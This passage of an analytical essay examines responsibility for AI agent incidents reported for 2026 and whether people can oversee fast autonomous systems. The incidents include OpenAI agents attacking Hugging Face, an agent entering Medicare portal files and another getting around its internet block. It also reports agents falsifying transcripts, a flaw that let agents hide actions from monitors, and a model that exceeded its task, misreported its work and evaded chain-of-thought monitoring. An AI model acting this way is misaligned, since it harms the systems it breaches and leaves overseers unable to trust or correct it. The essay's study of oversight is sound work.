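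OpenAI conceded in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have". "Could have" describes something that might have changed the outcome, while "should have" comes closer to admitting a failure of duty. The difference may be accidental, but it would matter to a court or regulator.

OpenAI did not blame its on-call staff, and doing so would probably have been unfair if nobody had told them when to stop a test. It has since introduced a rule that when monitoring software raises one of the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also promises clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

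Under the 30-minute rule, a responder who is unsure must now pause the test. In June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The rule makes the duty clearer and makes it fairer to blame someone who ignores it. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved the monitoring after studying this attack, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would detect a different attack.

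### Who investigated OpenAI?

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to study the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

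METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned remedies. OpenAI also chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the observations in May. METR could therefore explain much more about why the agents attacked than about why people failed to stop them. OpenAI remains the main public source on who at the company noticed what, and when.

OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It admits it was aware that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its substantive findings. This shows that investigators who need a company's permission to enter can feel pressure even when the company isn't paying them.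 The embedded evaluators whom AI companies have promised to host could face the same pressure every day.

A public authority can investigate a company without being invited. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. Such inquiries could establish what the on-call staff knew on 27 June and who accepted their advice. They may take much longer than METR's, and they usually aim mainly to decide whether someone broke the law, which is a narrower question than how to prevent the next attack.

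The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for future cases. AI companies would keep systematic records of their agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious incidents in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or at least review these investigations. To determine who was responsible, investigators would also need to examine the company's decisions and any warnings that staff dismissed.

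### The Medicare portal

The second case involved fewer parties. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian public health data got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach only in August. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but they did not discuss it. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which draws on reporting by Guardian Australia, says OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The message went to a general inbox that staff checked once a day.

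Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found further delays within the government, documented in emails and text messages. By then the breach was almost three months old. Services Australia could have secured its portal at any time if it had known that something was wrong. OpenAI knew in August and could have called a minister or the head of the agency.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, he said staff had regarded the breach as a technical problem and wanted to discuss it with technical staff on the Australian side. That is a reasonable way to fix a technical fault, but it meant the news had to pass up through two organisations before anyone with wider authority could respond.

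The cause of this breach was easy to identify, because one company's agent had entered one agency's system. OpenAI accepted that it should have told the people affected much sooner. Yet HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law. The federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI will probably face no penalty. OpenAI's review found no access to patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach minor. But the same lack of legal duties could have applied to a more harmful breach.

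The Medicare case therefore gives little support to the claim that sharing oversight makes responsibility disappear. It was fairly clear who was causally and morally responsible, but no one was legally liable because legislators had not created the duties that liability requires.

The Australian government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to set up an AI safety regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, and to require companies to report incidents within a fixed time. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such breaches, and that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a law on the subject.

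### Which remedies close which gaps?

A reporting deadline would have shortened the delay between August and September. When another OpenAI agent breached a system in New South Wales, the company told the state government within 48 hours, and Kwon attributed the speed to new monitoring. OpenAI now intends to notify people before it fully understands what has happened. The New South Wales case suggests that a two-day deadline is practical, but it came after weeks of public criticism, so it does not show how quickly companies would report without that pressure.

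However, a reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach doesn't limit how long discovery takes. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took longer to notice the breach than to report it. Such a deadline could reward a company for not looking. Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, which should make them more willing to report. It would be sensible to withhold that protection from companies without adequate monitoring. Companies can also search old records. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that, after the Hugging Face attack, it had checked hundreds of millions of records for similar intrusions into Australian government sites and found none.

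A deadline for notifying victims would have changed little for Hugging Face, which OpenAI contacted on the day it connected the two investigations. A duty to pass warnings up within OpenAI could have made more difference. The May team would have had to report what it saw to a named person, who would have had to decide whether the tests could continue. To avoid making that person a moral crumple zone, OpenAI would have to give them the authority to stop a test even when that delayed an important model.

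Assigning duties by name matters even more when several firms run a test together. Axios reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. When a developer hires a contractor to run such a test, the developer knows the model better, but the contractor may be the only one watching the test. Their agreement should say who monitors the model's connections to the outside world, because otherwise each may assume that the other does. It should also name who can stop the test and who must contact a victim, including at night and at weekends.

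Access to logs helps investigators establish what caused a harm. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack but could not tell which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection by comparing credentials and account names that appeared in both of their investigations. They did this voluntarily and quickly, but a company that feared a lawsuit might not. A regulator with the power to demand logs could make the comparison itself and look for the same account names in reports from other victims.

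The logs also have to be trustworthy. Medsker and Virmani want software to record an agent's actions as they happen, in a form that nobody can change later. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. Because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts, METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

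None of this compensates a victim. Under *joint and several liability*, someone harmed by several parties can recover the full amount from any one of them. Suppose the CT tool's faults and the hospital's poor staffing cause €100,000 of harm to a patient, and a court finds the maker 70 per cent and the hospital 30 per cent at fault. The patient can collect all €100,000 from the hospital, which can then claim €70,000 from the maker. If the maker has gone bankrupt, the hospital bears the loss instead of the patient. The patient doesn't have to work out each party's share, so the problem of many hands is left mostly to the organisations that created it.

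The EU's new Product Liability Directive works this way for defective products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers harm to individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under it. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. Joint liability also has a drawback, because claimants tend to pursue whoever has the most money. A hospital that might have to pay for a maker's mistakes could avoid useful tools or insist that the maker carry insurance.

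Australia is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system. It already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, under which a company is liable for bribes paid on its behalf unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors do not have to identify the manager who made the decision, which is often the hardest part of a case when many people were involved. A company accused of such an offence over an AI agent would have to produce evidence of its oversight, including who had the authority to stop the agent and what they did with the warnings they received.

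## Is oversight feasible for fast systems that act on their own?

Giving someone the authority to stop an AI agent helps only if they find out in time that it needs stopping. Critics give four main reasons to doubt that people can oversee systems that act quickly and on their own: the systems do too much too fast, nobody fully understands them, overseers lose the skill they need, and regulators know less than the companies they regulate. Each reason counts against only some kinds of oversight.

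### Speed and volume

Manheim and Homewood explain that whether a person watching a live system can prevent harm depends on how fast the system acts and how quickly harm follows, compared with how long the person takes to notice and react.

Responding to an AI system's misbehavior can take much longer than detecting it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be training offline got around the block on its internet access and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later.

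Suppose a company runs an agent service that issues refunds, changes customer records and sends messages. The service takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of which are harmful. At a steady pace, it would take more than 1,000 actions in two and a half hours.

If a reviewer needs two minutes to check an action, checking all 10,000 actions in a day takes about 333 hours. If each reviewer can do six hours of careful checking a day, the company needs about 56 reviewers. A bank might pay for that if one bad action could cost it millions, but most companies would lose their reason for using the agent. The work would also be dull, since each reviewer would come across a harmful action only about once every five or six days.

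The company could instead have a reviewer check a random 2 per cent of each day's actions after the agent has taken them. That is 200 actions, or slightly more than one reviewer's daily work. Suppose she recognises every harmful action she sees. Each harmful action has a 98 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, so all ten are left out on about 82 per cent of days (0.98¹⁰), and she finds at least one on the other 18 per cent. Over twenty days there are 200 harmful actions, and her chance of finding at least one rises to about 98 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰).

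On average, however, she finds only four of the 200 harmful actions, and only after they have taken effect. Review after the fact cannot prevent individual harms, but it can reveal a pattern. If most of the harmful actions have a common cause, such as a refund rule that the agent misapplies, finding a few may be enough to correct it and prevent more like them. If they have nothing in common, the company learns little about the 196 it missed.

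The result also depends on how common the harm is and how well the reviewer recognises it.

| Harmful actions | Share the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding at least one in a day | Chance over twenty days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten a day | All | 18% | 98% |
| Ten a day | Half | 10% | 87% |
| One a day | All | 2% | 33% |
| One in twenty days | All | 2% on the day it happens | 2% |

Sampling therefore works well for frequent mistakes but badly for rare disasters. It also matters whether the company can undo the harm. Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks, which sometimes discover a fraud in time to reverse the transaction. The company could correct a wrong refund the next day, but it could not recall personal data that the agent had sent to a stranger.

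Most services of this kind act too quickly and too often for people to approve every action. People can still review recurring or reversible mistakes later, and software can enforce limits.

### Opacity

Complex AI systems may also be too hard to understand. *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?* (Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller, 2025), an editorial for a special issue on AI in the life sciences, argues that large neural networks and generative AI make it harder for people to understand a system and make decisions about it. It concludes that complete oversight may no longer be viable in some contexts, but that well-chosen interventions can still preserve accountability and safety.

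Complete oversight of large neural networks is already impossible if it means understanding how they reached every result. But an overseer often needs to know only whether the result is right. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context* discusses software that transcribes investigative interviews. The paper acknowledges the objection that people often cannot second-guess an AI system's output unless the mistake is obvious. An examiner can still check and correct a transcript, and the person interviewed can object to inaccuracies.

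The paper also points out that human transcribers' biases are hard to measure because they may vary with the transcriber's sympathy for each suspect. A model's bias is more consistent, so people can test for it. In this respect, a model may be easier to oversee than a person, even though nobody fully understands how the model works.

Checking is much harder without independent evidence such as a recording. Manheim and Homewood cite predictive policing, where feedback can hide a system's errors. If software sends more officers to one neighbourhood, they will probably record more crime there, which makes the prediction look correct. A reviewer could read every log without noticing the problem, because the records come from the same patrols. She would need independent evidence, such as a survey of crime victims.

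Opacity is therefore a strong argument against oversight that depends on following a system's reasoning or on checking results that nobody can verify independently. It is a much weaker argument against limits on what a system may do, since a bank can cap an agent's payments without knowing why the agent makes them.

### Lost skill

Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they no longer use may also apply to people who oversee AI. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, may no longer be able to notice what a contract strategically leaves out. If lack of practice were the only problem, regular work without AI could keep case-by-case oversight feasible, though it would take some working time.

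The article's own figures suggest that oversight is harder still when the model is more accurate than the person overseeing it. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, experts with PhDs answer about 65 per cent correctly, while the leading model in 2026 scores about 94 per cent. An expert who replaced the model's answer whenever she disagreed with it would bring its score down to her own 65 per cent. More practice might raise her score a little, but it is unlikely to close the gap, because she is already an expert.

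An overseer could still help if she knew which of her disagreements with the system to trust. Laux notes that the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act told people not to interfere with a system if doing so would increase the risks or harm its performance. This is sensible advice, but she can follow it reliably only if she can already tell when interfering would have those effects, in which case she would hardly need it.

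Test scores may exaggerate the problem, because exam questions have definite answers and contain all the information needed to answer them. An overseer at work may have information the system lacks. The argument from lost skill is strongest when the system outperforms the overseer and she has no extra information.

Even then, people can measure outcomes, test the system for known weaknesses and enforce limits, which require different skills from the task itself. But somebody still has to know which test answers are right. If a law firm stopped training anyone to draft contracts, it would eventually have nobody who could judge the AI's contracts. Loss of skill could therefore weaken these other kinds of oversight too, though probably more slowly.

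### Unequal knowledge

Regulators and outside auditors usually know less about an AI system than the company that made it. According to the World Economic Forum article, the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. Companies also have reasons to keep this advantage. Manheim and Homewood point out that a firm may hide its failures, or at least not look for them very hard. They see this as a reason for outside review, and also see a strong argument against letting firms keep accidents secret.

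Manheim and Homewood would require developers and deployers to explain why their supervision is sufficient for each risk. A regulator could reject a weak explanation without having a better design of its own, because finding a gap in an argument usually takes less knowledge than building the system. The regulator would still struggle to ask about a danger that the company had left out.

*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities when they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The reviewers presumably knew less about these systems than OpenAI's staff, but with access they still found important flaws. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production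 safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's statement.

Companies know more about their systems than outsiders do, which is a good reason not to rely on what they choose to report. Outside oversight is still feasible if examiners have access to the systems and can return to check whether problems have been fixed.

The table shows how the four arguments affect four readings of "oversight".

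| Argument | Judging each action before it takes effect | Reviewing actions afterwards | Setting limits in advance | Outside audit and regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and volume | Defeated, unless actions can wait and the company can afford the reviewers | Stands for recurring or reversible harms | Stands | Mostly stands |
| Opacity | Defeated where nobody can check the result independently | Stands where mistakes eventually come to light | Stands for limits on actions | Weakened; examiners must test what the system does |
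| Lost skill | Defeated where the machine does the task better and the overseer has no extra information | Weakened over time | Weakened over time | Weakened over time |
| Unequal knowledge | Little affected if the overseer works for the company | Little affected inside the company | Weakened if only the company can check the limits | Defeated if it relies on the company's reports; stands with access and follow-up |

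### Limits set in advance

Setting limits in advance is the most feasible form of oversight under these arguments. Baum and Laux suggest that the speed, opacity and scale of AI agents may make live monitoring and later review insufficient, but that anticipatory oversight, in which people set and revise a system's limits before it acts, remains viable. The position paper *The Human Oversight Fallacy* similarly recommends moving from reactive approval towards control built into the structure. It warns that oversight could remain an illusion of control unless people spell out the conditions that make it meaningful.

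Limits are useful because they apply to every action, at the machine's own speed. If an agent has no permission to delete records, nobody has to watch for deletions. Engineers have long relied on such limits. Manheim and Homewood mention infusion pumps with permitted dose ranges, flight guidance systems that crews may use only at certain speeds and altitudes, and industrial robots in safety cages. People also monitor all three continuously, so the limits are not the only safeguard.

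Limits are easiest to set for a few measurable quantities, such as a dose or an altitude. They are harder to set for an agent that can do many different things. Suppose the company lets its agent refund up to €50 at a time. If all 10,000 of its daily actions were refunds, the agent could give away €500,000 without breaking the rule. A cap on the daily total would prevent this, but somebody has to think of it. Even then, the agent might write to customers promising refunds that the company would have to honour.

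This need for foresight is the most serious objection to relying on limits alone. According to Manheim and Homewood, limits are enough without human oversight only if designers have formally described all the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limits must hold. That is possible for a fuel pump, but not for a system with an open-ended range of actions or changing surroundings. Some researchers hope to build models of the world that would let them prove an AI system safe, but until that work succeeds, designers have to set limits for each application separately.

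A good limit can also stop working when a system is put to a new use, even if nobody has changed the limit. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety depends on having someone inside who can take over when rain blocks its sensors. This fails if the owner starts using the car to transport children. Another car might be programmed to pull over and wait for instructions if something goes wrong, but if a company uses it for deliveries, there may be nobody inside to notice that it has stopped.

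Somebody also has to check that the limits hold. In September, for example, a configuration error let the OpenAI agent get past the block on its internet access. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after fixing the flaws and barring internet access. Testing limits by attacking them is good practice, but it reveals only the flaws that the attackers find and report.

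Baum and Laux probably draw too sharp a contrast between anticipatory oversight and the other kinds. Their definition requires revising a system's limits, and to do that someone has to read logs, samples and alerts. That reader also faces the problems of speed and opacity, but less severely, because they have weeks to look for patterns.

Anticipatory oversight works best when the company limits the damage that a single action, or a day's actions together, can do. If it can lose at most €5,000 in a day, it can afford to learn from a small sample. A rule such as "treat customers fairly" is much less useful, because software cannot easily enforce it and people would have to go back to judging individual cases.

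### Using AI to watch AI

Software can read far more actions than people can. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system checks GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, its actions and their wider context for signs that an agent has gone beyond the user's instructions, for example by accessing sensitive information without permission. OpenAI says the system can also stop activity that may be unauthorised.

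Suppose the company with the refund agent has an AI monitor read all 10,000 actions. The monitor flags eight of the ten harmful ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That makes about 108 alerts a day, which one reviewer can check in under four hours. She sees eight harmful actions a day, compared with the one or so a week she found in the random sample. If the service holds each flagged action until she has reviewed it, she can also prevent the harm.

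However, about 100 of the 108 alerts are false, so she may start dismissing them without much thought. The monitor also misses two harmful actions every day, which go ahead, and checking only flagged actions will never catch them.

Those misses are especially worrying if the agent and the monitor are similar models. A model that does not recognise an action as harmful when it is the agent may also fail to recognise it when it is the monitor. The problem becomes circular when AI systems help to build or test the monitors meant to oversee them. If an agent testing OpenAI's defences found a hole and did not report it, the test results would look the same as if there were no hole. Asking a second copy of the agent to check the first would not rule this out.

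A company can find some of the harmful actions its monitor misses by having a person check a random sample of the actions the monitor did not flag. If the monitor misses two harmful actions a day and the reviewer checks 2 per cent of unflagged actions, it would take about 100 days to have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one miss. The company could find the blind spot sooner by also using a monitor from a different developer, or by planting known harmful actions of many kinds.

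People also have to check that the monitor receives every action. A company could truthfully claim that its monitor reads everything sent to it even while agents were hiding hundreds of actions through a flaw like the one METR and Redwood found. Comparing the number of actions in a tamper-proof log with the number monitored could reveal this.

### When no arrangement is good enough

Manheim and Homewood argue that meaningful supervision is not always possible. They want companies to record what risk each oversight method addresses, the conditions it depends on, how it can fail and when someone will review it. The company with the refund agent might write that its 2 per cent sample finds recurring mistakes but would probably miss a rare disaster. If the record listed no other method for rare disasters, managers would have to decide whether to narrow the agent's use, accept the risk or withdraw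 the agent.

Limiting human review to irreversible actions can make oversight feasible again. Suppose 200 of the agent's 10,000 daily actions are irreversible, such as deleting records or sending data outside the company. Requiring human approval for those 200 would take about as much time as checking the random sample, but the reviewer could stop a harmful action before it took effect. The company would have to identify the irreversible actions correctly, and it would lose the sample's information about the other actions unless it checked the sample as well.

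OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities, which it planned to offer at first only to a group of testers and later to more people doing defensive work. This reduces the number of people who might misuse the model, but it does little about what agents do during OpenAI's own training and tests, where the incidents of 2026 began.

Sometimes it is reasonable to accept a risk. Manheim and Homewood suggest that AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, arguably needs no further oversight, because its use of AI models adds little risk. When a chatbot's developer publishes the model itself, others can run and retrain it, and the developer can no longer oversee it or keep its safeguards in place. Manheim and Homewood consider such releases reasonable if the developer makes a case for them, for example that the benefits outweigh the foreseeable misuse, but they add that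 this could soon change for the most advanced models.

The developer should state this openly, partly because other people may bear the risk. Customers cannot object to the risk of an agent leaking their data if the company assures them that a human oversees it. Manheim and Homewood also warn that developers can easily dismiss an application as harmless entertainment without considering what it might do.

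The remaining option is to withhold the system. Manheim and Homewood cite Mitchell and others, who argued in a 2025 paper that nobody should ever build fully autonomous general systems. Companies usually face a narrower decision about whether to release one model. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after tests found that it sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking with the user, and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). These faults are particularly serious for oversight because a user who relies on an agent's own account of its work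 cannot correct what the agent leaves out. According to Mint, the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the danger of unauthorised actions.

The delay lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the main safety findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested,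 which makes good test results less reassuring.

These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show how much OpenAI improved on the model it had shelved. The tendency to omit obstacles does resemble one of the reasons for shelving that model, since both concern a model's reports to users about its work. OpenAI may have judged the remaining fault minor, or expected its stronger safeguards to compensate. Mowshowitz doubts that those safeguards would be enough when it mattered most, and expects chain-of-thought monitoring to lose much of its value.

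The case shows that a company can withhold a model even when it is competing hard for customers and investors. It is weaker evidence that companies will withhold models whenever they should, because both times OpenAI ran the tests and decided what counted as good enough. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification. Even without a court order, OpenAI could publish in advance which test results would stop a release. Outsiders could then check whether GPT-6.2 Astra had met the standard its predecessor failed, or whether the standard had changed.
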